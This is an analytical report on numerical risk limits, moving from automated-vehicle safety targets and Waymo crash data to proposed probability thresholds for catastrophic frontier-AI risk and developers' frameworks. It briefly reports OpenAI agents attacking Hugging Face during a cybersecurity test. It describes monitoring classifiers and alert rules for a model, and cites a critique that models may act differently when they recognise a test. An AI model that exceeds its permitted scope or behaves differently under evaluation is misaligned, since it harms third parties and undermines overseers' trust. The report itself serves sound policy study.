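| 12 mph | 120 million miles | 0.83 | 1.4 times |
| 25 mph | 250 million miles | 0.40 | 3 times |
| 40 mph | 400 million miles | 0.25 | 4.8 times |
| 65 mph | 650 million miles | 0.15 | 7.8 times |

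The last column is only a rough guide, since the human death rate also varies with the type of road. A vehicle that averages 65 mph is probably on a highway with no pedestrians or crossing traffic. Human driving causes fewer deaths per mile there, so the target is less demanding than 7.8 times suggests. American rural roads have about one and a half times the death rate of urban ones. A shuttle in a busy town center meets many pedestrians but rarely moves fast enough to kill one. Ciuffo and colleagues would therefore let manufacturers count deaths per kilometer or per trip instead, and set a threshold for the particular roads the vehicle will use.

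They also point out that crash statistics mix careful drivers with drunk, tired and distracted ones. The regulation asks manufacturers to consider data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles where such data exist, but the figure of 10⁻⁷ isn't based on such data.

### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful human driver as its safety standard and sets no numerical target. To pass its self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles for judging safety. These must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

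A vehicle could satisfy one aim and not the other. Suppose that over some distance average drivers would cause ten deaths and careful ones six. An automated fleet that caused eight would make the roads safer but drive worse than a careful person. It might well pass under the European definition, since it adds no risk compared with ordinary manual driving. Conversely, a fleet could drive as well as careful people but be so cheap and convenient that traffic grows and total crashes rise. If its crash rate were 80% lower, however, people would have to travel five times as far in automated vehicles before that happened.

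The UK government was still consulting on the principles in June 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

The UN regulation uses almost the same words. According to UN News (2026), its main requirements are that automated vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring performance after the vehicles go on sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the text on June 24, 2026. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more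 than a fifth of the countries in a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards object within six months of a July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026).

Officials have not agreed on how to tell whether a machine drives that well. Shortly before the vote, the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed that each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard, allowing for national differences. The manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or describe the behavior it expects of a careful driver.

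Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, uses a reference driver in some of its research, an imaginary person who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. Waymo can compare its software with this driver in a potential collision, but it cannot calculate the driver's crash rate per mile, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. The British standard is thus stricter than a comparison with the average driver but harder to check against crash statistics.

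### What the miles can show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/T bound, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. If deaths occurred at the human rate, it would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years for the second. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before releasing their vehicles.

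Waymo's driverless taxis have now almost covered the shorter distance. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts below are calculated from the reductions it publishes.

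| Outcome of the crash | Expected with average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Death alone | Not reported | Not reported | Too few miles to test |

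Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to settle the comparison with average drivers in these places, and the comparison for serious injuries is close to settled. With only three crashes, the underlying average could be anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right.

That benchmark has weaknesses, some of which favor the human drivers. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in its count of all injuries. It adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but it can't adjust for the time of day. Its cars are newer than average, though an insurance study over 25 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims even compared with recent models. The data cover only surface streets in cities without much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars keep to urban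 roads mapped in advance. The totals combine many versions of the software, so they are better evidence of the program's record over the years than of how well the current version drives. Waymo publishes its own results, but it takes the crash data from reports it must file with federal regulators, and outsiders can repeat the analysis.

Deaths are still too rare to show reliably whether the fleet meets the European figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the fleet averaged 25 mph, it has driven about 10.9 million hours, and at that rate one would expect 1.1 deaths. A fleet that exactly met the figure would have a 34% chance of driving that long without a death, and one twice as dangerous would have an 11% chance, so one could not reliably tell the two apart from a record with no deaths. It is also unclear which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles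 that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's method counts such a crash, although a driver in the Waymo's position could have done little about it.

Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of data by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the test includes only crashes that people caused, so it can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a person would have avoided.

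European manufacturers face the same problem before they sell any vehicles. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest simulating many scenarios and weighting each by how often it occurs. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 hours, and the simulated vehicle kills the child in one of every 5,000 such cases, that scenario contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a fifth of the indicative figure. Another method is to break a failure into parts and test them separately. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, both should miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million, provided that their errors are independent. They may not be in heavy fog, which can affect both sensors. The guidance acknowledges that simulation is only as reliable as its list of scenarios. The calculations for reactors and the Shuttle had the same weakness.

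### Negligent driving and shifted risk

Koopman, the safety engineer who doubts that aviation's goal is strict enough, argues that a lower average death rate does not make an automated vehicle acceptably safe. A person who runs a red light and kills someone can't use years of careful driving as a defense, and Koopman would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt, so the problem did not show up in the injury figures.

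He also objects that an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers would kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and automated vehicles would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would double, even though pedestrians get no benefit from the ride.

The European definition of unreasonable risk would allow this, because it concerns the combined risk to occupants and other road users. But the regulation separately bars the vehicle from putting the lives of people inside it above those of people outside. The British government planned to include a fairness principle so that automated vehicles would not harm vulnerable road users, according to PACTS (2024), a body that advises Parliament on transport safety.

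Those who favor a statistical test reply that delaying deployment also kills people. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. On this view, the people saved by a lower average crash rate matter as much as the victims of a software error, even though nobody can identify them. A regulator can check for shifted risk by counting pedestrian injuries separately. Waymo does this and reports a larger reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians than in injury crashes overall.

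That answers the worry about pedestrians well, at least for injuries, which are numerous enough to count, but it is less convincing on negligence. Driving past stopped school buses is dangerous even if it has not yet hurt enough children to change the statistics, and a regulator can simply forbid it. The British test allows for this because it covers legal as well as safe driving. Waymo itself makes its claim to be "safe enough" in a safety case before each release, and uses its crash record only later, to check whether the safety case was sound.

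### Why a number can work on the road

Regulators of automated vehicles can base an acceptable death rate on human driving, because governments already count road deaths. They can argue about whether to match the average driver or a careful one, but either choice gives the manufacturer a target based on actual driving. Regulators of the first nuclear reactors had no similar baseline.

The fleet also makes millions of mostly independent trips, so evidence builds up quickly. European manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and report fully on their vehicles' performance every year. If a calculated risk was ten times too low, the injury figures would probably show the error long before there were enough deaths to do so.

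A crash usually kills a few people at most. If regulators set the number too loosely, people will die because of it, but regulators will have time to notice and either tighten the requirement or take the vehicles off the road. An error of the same size in a target for reactor accidents might go unnoticed until an accident forced a whole region to evacuate.

Software can weaken the last two advantages. Thousands of cars may run the same program, so a bad update or an attack on the company's servers could make many of them fail at once. Their trips would then no longer be independent, and the harm could extend beyond one crash. Ordinary driving records give little information about this risk. Ciuffo and colleagues note that Europe has limited experience in evaluating the risk from attacks on automated vehicles, and refer manufacturers to a separate UN regulation on cybersecurity.

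## The case for numerical limits on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

Regulators of automated vehicles can take a number from human driving. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, offer no such baseline, because the disasters that worry people most have never happened. Nobody has yet used a model to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Some researchers still want governments to say how large a chance of catastrophe is too large. Their case has five steps:

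1. Society already limits the risk from other hazardous technologies.
2. Frontier AI could do as much harm as those technologies, or more.
3. Most of the people it endangers have not agreed to the risk.
4. A public authority should therefore state the highest acceptable risk before a developer deploys a model.
5. The developer should have to show that its model is below that level.

People who accept all five steps can still disagree about the number, and about whether it should be a hard limit.

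### One in 100 million per year

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has proposed a figure for acceptable extinction risk. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony of December 2, 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Russell said the risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and compared it to the background risk from asteroids. In a press interview, reposted as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he gave a range of one in 100 million to one in a billion. He reasoned that if one in ten million per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the figure for extinction has to be lower.

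Russell's nuclear comparison doesn't hold up well. He told an audience in New Delhi that European plants must stay below one in ten million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), but Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports the example as one in a million. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of four industries for the International Center for Future Generations, puts the French threshold for reactor failure at 10⁻⁵. The US benchmark for core damage is 10⁻⁴ per year, a thousand times looser than the figure Mint reports, and the world's reactors have melted down at roughly the US benchmark rate. Starting from 10⁻⁴ and making the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, as Russell does, would give a tolerable risk of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per year.

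The asteroid comparison rests on a separate argument that people should not add much to a danger nature already poses. It allows more added risk than the NRC's safety goals, which let a reactor add only 0.1% to background risk. The same 0.1% rule would limit AI risk to 10⁻¹¹ per year.

Russell contrasts his limit with the 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe that some heads of AI companies have given. In New Delhi he said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That figure compares a yearly limit with probabilities that have no stated period. Spread evenly over a decade, a 10% chance is about 1% per year, which is a million times his limit and a thousand times the looser limit of 10⁻⁵. A developer who believed the 10% estimate would therefore fail to meet either limit.

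### Using one threshold to set another

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a method for setting limits but do not propose a number. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be, from capability thresholds, which define the abilities that require a developer to add safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Capability is an imperfect measure of risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. But developers can test for capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risk. They can measure the computing power used in training even more easily, but it is such a poor guide to risk that Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely.

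They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company chooses an acceptable risk, models how the harm could happen, and works backward to the capabilities that would make it too likely. NRC staff did something similar when they derived a core damage frequency from the health objectives.

As an invented example, suppose a government decides that a developer's model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts believe that two groups a year attempt such an attack, and that the developer's safeguards would keep nine groups in ten from getting help. The model then helps 0.2 groups a year on average, so it may raise a group's chance of success by at most

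10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

or 0.05 percentage points. Experts decide which capabilities would provide that much help, and the developer tests for them. But if 20 groups a year are trying, the same model adds 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

This is why Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. A developer whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or do more testing, but would not automatically have to stop. Their threshold is therefore closer to aviation's order-of-magnitude goal than to a hard limit.

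They see several advantages in having the number anyway. It concerns harm directly, while a capability threshold may restrict something harmless. It also puts different dangers on one scale. If a developer's rules allow a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disastrous cyberattack but only a 1-in-100,000 chance of an equally deadly biological one, the developer should probably shift some effort to cybersecurity. They concede that risk estimates would show this even without a threshold. A company that commits to a number in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A regulator that specifies only the acceptable level of risk leaves developers free to invent better safeguards.

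Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on a numerical limit mainly because the risk estimates are unreliable. General-purpose models also have more uses than anyone can foresee, so the regulator has to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues would focus on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held accountable instead of the developer.

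A threshold also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates, as it does in other industries. One suggested remedy is to ask different experts about different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one expert to steer the result, but errors in the same direction multiply. If five experts each give half the true probability for a different step, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

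### Proposals without a fixed number

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) states most of its thresholds in words. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the scientific literature, where "substantial" means greater than detectable. Some of the paper's examples use letters in place of numbers, including one in which AI speeds up AI research by "y%" and raises the likelihood of losing control by "z%".

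Raman and colleagues handle uncertainty with safety margins. The threshold for a model that the public can download might be halfway to the ability of a human expert, because nobody can recall the model after release. Test results need a margin too. Suppose the threshold is a 10% improvement in people's performance on a dangerous task, and a trial finds 8%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 13%. The average is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it, so they would want a larger trial.

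In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk could remain after safeguards. They want developers to publish their own estimates of total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has identified, even if the estimates are guesses. They say the purpose is largely to let critics attack the numbers. Publishing estimates would make companies' judgments easier to examine, but a company could choose a convenient number.

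Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they do not list this among the points of general agreement. The experts did not agree on how to justify a particular level either. They were never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey can't show how much support thresholds have.

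| Proposal | Number | Harm | Unit | Who sets it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, as quoted by PC Gamer | 1 in 100 million | Human extinction | Per year | Governments | Yes, as a condition of release |
| Koessler and colleagues | Left open | Deaths, economic damage and other large-scale harm | Possibly per year, for each type of harm | Ideally regulators, though companies could start now | No, it informs decisions |
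| Raman and colleagues | Mostly verbal, with some blanks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other severe harms | Mostly per model | Regulators, with input from many groups | Some thresholds would stop a model, others would trigger more safeguards |
| Behrens and Özcan | Left open | Large-scale harm to the public | Left open | Government agencies, as in other industries | Yes |
| Collman and colleagues | Chosen by each developer | Total harm to society | Per developer's overall approach | The developer | The developer should stop if risk exceeds expected benefits |

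### How far the precedents go

Society already limits the risk from hazardous technologies, if goals and verbal criteria count as limits. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies must show their products are safe enough. AI developers, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. But Behrens and Özcan chose these industries partly for their well-developed systems for assessing risk, so the comparison can't show that hazardous technologies usually have such systems.

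They also describe the US benchmark for core damage as something every operator must meet, although the NRC has refused to apply its safety goals to individual plants. Koessler and colleagues similarly present one in a billion per flight hour as a figure that aircraft should not exceed, but the FAA accepts up to three times that. Food regulators set binding numbers, such as maximum pesticide residues, but inspectors can measure residues on food, so these numbers are more like capability thresholds than limits on the probability of a disaster. The Dutch limits for hazardous sites and the American limits for rocket launches come closest, among the precedents in earlier sections, to what Russell wants.

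Behrens and Özcan observe that safety rules often come only after a disaster. The United States passed a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Supporters of a limit on AI risk reasonably say that governments should not wait for an AI catastrophe. But governments that act early must choose a number without accident records like those that helped aviation regulators choose theirs.

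### What harm the limit would cover

Some people who build AI systems believe the second premise. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one estimate, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports others of 20% and sometimes far higher. Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne who spoke on the same panel as Russell, told Mint that she considered the risks serious but did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

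The argument holds even for low estimates of the risk. A 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction over the next decade is about 10⁻⁶ per year, a hundred times Russell's limit. But a developer would need extraordinary confidence to claim that its model met that limit.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that nobody has defined the danger precisely. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is, and he thinks "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. He also asks what could be "similarly bad" to extinction. This is a serious problem for a numerical limit, because AI analysts would have to define a failure before calculating its probability, as aircraft engineers do. "An attacker uses the model's help to release a pathogen that kills over 1,000 people" is specific enough to analyze. But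 a limit on specific scenarios leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, which are much of what worries Collman and colleagues.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* quotes Russell's complaint that governments are letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Airline passengers choose to fly, but people who have never used an AI system are exposed to this risk without choosing it, much as the neighbors of a chemical plant are, and they can't move away from it.

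However, nobody individually consents to traffic or air pollution either. Governments decide on everyone's behalf, so a government that allows AI development has arguably consented for its citizens. It has not consented for people in other countries, who would bear the same risk of extinction. They might also suffer more from smaller disasters, since Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poorer one. But patients who might benefit from an AI-designed drug have not consented to a delay either. The lack of consent is a good reason for public bodies, preferably from more than one country, to choose the level of risk, but not a reason to choose any particular level.

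### Who has to prove what

Stuart Russell argued in a statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), that developers should have to demonstrate safety "rigorously" to regulators before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He repeated the argument in September 2026, calling for a barrier that developers may cross only after showing that their systems have the necessary safety properties, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

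The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. A model that nobody understands could be released if regulators had to prove it dangerous, but not if developers had to prove it safe. Raman and colleagues want developers to prove safety through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Some protection may have to start before release, because someone could steal a dangerous model by then, and Collman and colleagues warn that training itself can be dangerous.

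It is hard to see how a developer could prove that it meets a very low limit. By the 3/T bound, showing from experience alone that the risk is below 10⁻⁴ per year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million. The evidence would have to come from understanding how the model works. But Russell himself testified that it is very difficult to put a percentage on extinction risk, partly because people don't understand these systems.

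Until that changes, his limit would probably amount to a ban on any model that might plausibly pose such a risk. He might accept that, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But for a ban, deciding which models to cover matters more than setting a precise number, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ might well stop the same models as one of 10⁻⁸.

In his Senate statement, Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems would not do certain unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He called such proof necessary but not sufficient for safety, and he gave no probability. Like aviation's single-failure rule, this requirement would let regulators reject a design without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

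For deliberate misuse, developers also lack some of the necessary information. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors. In the biological example, the developer could test whether its safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, but it couldn't prove that only two groups were trying rather than 20. The government would have to supply the number of groups or take responsibility for the uncertainty.

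### Per year, per model or per developer

Suppose governments agreed on a limit of 10⁻⁴ per year, which is far looser than Russell's, and applied it to each developer. With ten developers, the total risk could be

10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ per year

and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻³)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Other units would give different totals.

| What the limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to | Highest total risk per year | Chance over ten years |
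|---|---|---|
| All developers together, each year | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% |
| Each of ten developers, each year | 10⁻³ | 1.0% |
| Each new model, if ten developers release three a year | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3.0% |
| Each of five types of catastrophe, for each of ten developers, each year | 5 × 10⁻³ | 4.9% |

The table assumes that every developer uses the full allowance and that the catastrophes are independent. If the developers' models share flaws, catastrophes would tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one would be somewhat lower. If competition makes every developer more careless, the total risk could be higher than the separate estimates suggest.

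The public cares about the total risk, but regulators would have to divide it among developers or models. If ten developers split a total limit of 10⁻⁴ equally, each would get 10⁻⁵. If an eleventh arrived, regulators would have to shrink each share or raise the total. A company could also double its allowance under a per-developer limit by splitting in two, or get around a per-model limit by describing a new model as an update.

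A year may also be too short a period for a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months could suit companies' planning, but they note that terrorists might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm from this year's model might come after the period ends. A model that anyone can download may keep adding risk for decades. At 10⁻⁴ per year, the total would be about 0.2% over 20 years. For such a model, it makes more sense to limit the total risk over the time people might use it.

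Regulators also need a baseline for measuring risk. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, which is the risk the AI system adds. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But Raman and colleagues warn against comparing each new model only with those already available. If 100 successive models each added 0.01 percentage points of risk, each could meet a limit of 10⁻⁴, but together they would add a full percentage point. A fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with an internet search and no AI, would prevent this. However, it would also hold later developers responsible for risk that earlier models had already created.

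### Expected deaths and extinction

With about 8 billion people alive, Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ per year corresponds to an average of 80 deaths a year, fewer than half the number killed in the Lauda Air crash. This average understates the harm of extinction, which would also eliminate every later generation and any chance to learn from the mistake.

An expected-deaths test can also permit very large gambles. Imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing extinction, or 80 million expected deaths, whose medical discoveries would otherwise prevent 100 million deaths. The model would pass the test. Raman and colleagues would refuse to release it, because they regard intolerable risks as absolute, meaning that no benefit could justify them. Many people would probably agree in this case. But no developer could demonstrate that the probability of extinction is zero, so even an absolute limit requires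 someone to decide how small the chance must be.

Including future people makes extinction count for more, but how much more is mostly a guess. Benthall points out that the exposure would then include all human life until the sun burns out. If the number of future people would otherwise be a thousand times today's population, an extinction risk of 10⁻⁸ per year means an average loss of about 80,000 lives a year, and if it would be a million times, the average loss is about 80 million.

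Existing limits don't settle the question either. The Dutch limit on each person's risk would allow a 10⁻⁶ chance of extinction per year, while the Dutch criterion for societal risk, 10⁻³/N², would allow only about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ for 8 billion deaths. The two differ by almost 17 orders of magnitude. Nobody designed them for extinction, but limits also vary widely for much smaller accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable frequencies for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year across industries and countries.

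They suspect that AI regulators will therefore need to compare costs and benefits systematically, which few other regulators have attempted. Maritime regulators took an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used companies' revenue to measure the benefits. That method would miss much of AI's potential benefit, since a fundamental scientific discovery may bring the AI's developer little revenue.

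Regulators could set separate limits for disasters of different sizes. A single target for every catastrophe, as in aviation, would be the same for a small terrorist attack as for human extinction. For an attack that might kill 1,000 people, regulators could weigh costs against benefits and adjust the limit as they learned from failed attempts and smaller attacks. They would have to base a limit on extinction mainly on how much caution people want, because nobody would be left to revise it afterward.

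## What AI developers and laws use instead of a probability limit

The largest AI developers use capability thresholds and describe the remaining risk in words such as "low" or "acceptable", rather than setting a probability limit like Russell's. No law in the United States or the European Union requires such a limit. Lawmakers in California and New York have set numerical thresholds for how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but no maximum probability for one.

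### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, shows how a capability threshold works. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the associated risks. A model at the Critical level must have such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

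In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the safeguards that followed:

- OpenAI applied its strictest isolation rules to Astra, and many training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.
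- It extended monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and automated investigators follow up anything suspicious.
- It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

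The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, identified Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

Crossing a capability threshold obliges the company to add safeguards, but it doesn't prevent a release. The company decides separately whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. An auditor could check whether staff respond to alerts within 30 minutes, but not whether they have "sufficiently" minimized a risk, because the framework's wording doesn't define how much risk may remain.

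### Numbers for capability, words for risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines some capability thresholds numerically. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. For example, if a normal year of progress were equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

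Anthropic defines its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons in words rather than as a number. A model crosses the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. For models that cross it, Anthropic's protections include classifiers to block dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users are exempt from them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

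Anthropic also recommends an industry-wide standard under which developers of such models should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the model or by stealing it. The word "significantly" leaves room for disagreement. If a model raised a group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, analysts could disagree about whether the increase was significant, because the chance would triple but rise by only 0.002 percentage points.

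In a 2024 post on safety cases, Anthropic's researchers suggested that the argument should ideally support "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had no such bound in its central promise, which was to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to meet its industry-wide standard regardless of what other developers do. It reasons that the public faces the combined risk from every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

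In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI cautiously supports the change. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments Anthropic would not follow, but that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the policy and how its competitors react.

The argument from competition explains why one company might refuse to bind itself to a limit, but it is not an argument against a limit that binds every company. Anthropic takes a similar view, and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

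### What "very low" means

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, describing the model's abilities and test results. The recent cards also rate alignment risk, the risk that the model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, for Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

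| Model | Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Catastrophic risks from deployment | "Low" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Alignment risk | "Very low" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Alignment risk | "Very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Alignment risk | "Very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
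| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Misalignment risk | "Low" |

The two ratings for Opus 4.8 do not necessarily conflict, because the first also covers other dangers, such as help with weapons. The comparison for Opus 5 comes from a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*. Mythos Preview is an earlier and more powerful Anthropic model.

Anthropic's policy does not attach a probability to either "low" or "very low". It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it must analyze the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. But the rules for these reports include no rating scale, and no rating obliges Anthropic to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed.

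Comparisons between models give the ratings some meaning. Anthropic judged Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". It noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. This approach is reasonable, and aviation engineers also learn from earlier designs, but it makes the new rating depend on the old one.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic applied an older model's risk profile to Opus 4.8 instead of writing a new risk report. Anthropic did this because Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond the older model, Mythos Preview. The critique also questions the evidence for the "very low" risk rating, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and some of the AI models that graded Opus 4.8's behavior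 were very similar to it. It argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence allows, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

A rating without a scale can also hide gradual change. Suppose "very low" covered any risk up to 1 in 1,000, and the first model to get the rating had a risk of 1 in 100,000. If each new model doubled the risk, the first seven would all be rated "very low", although the seventh would be 64 times as dangerous as the first. The meaning of aviation's "extremely remote" changed too, but engineers can now look up the number for it.

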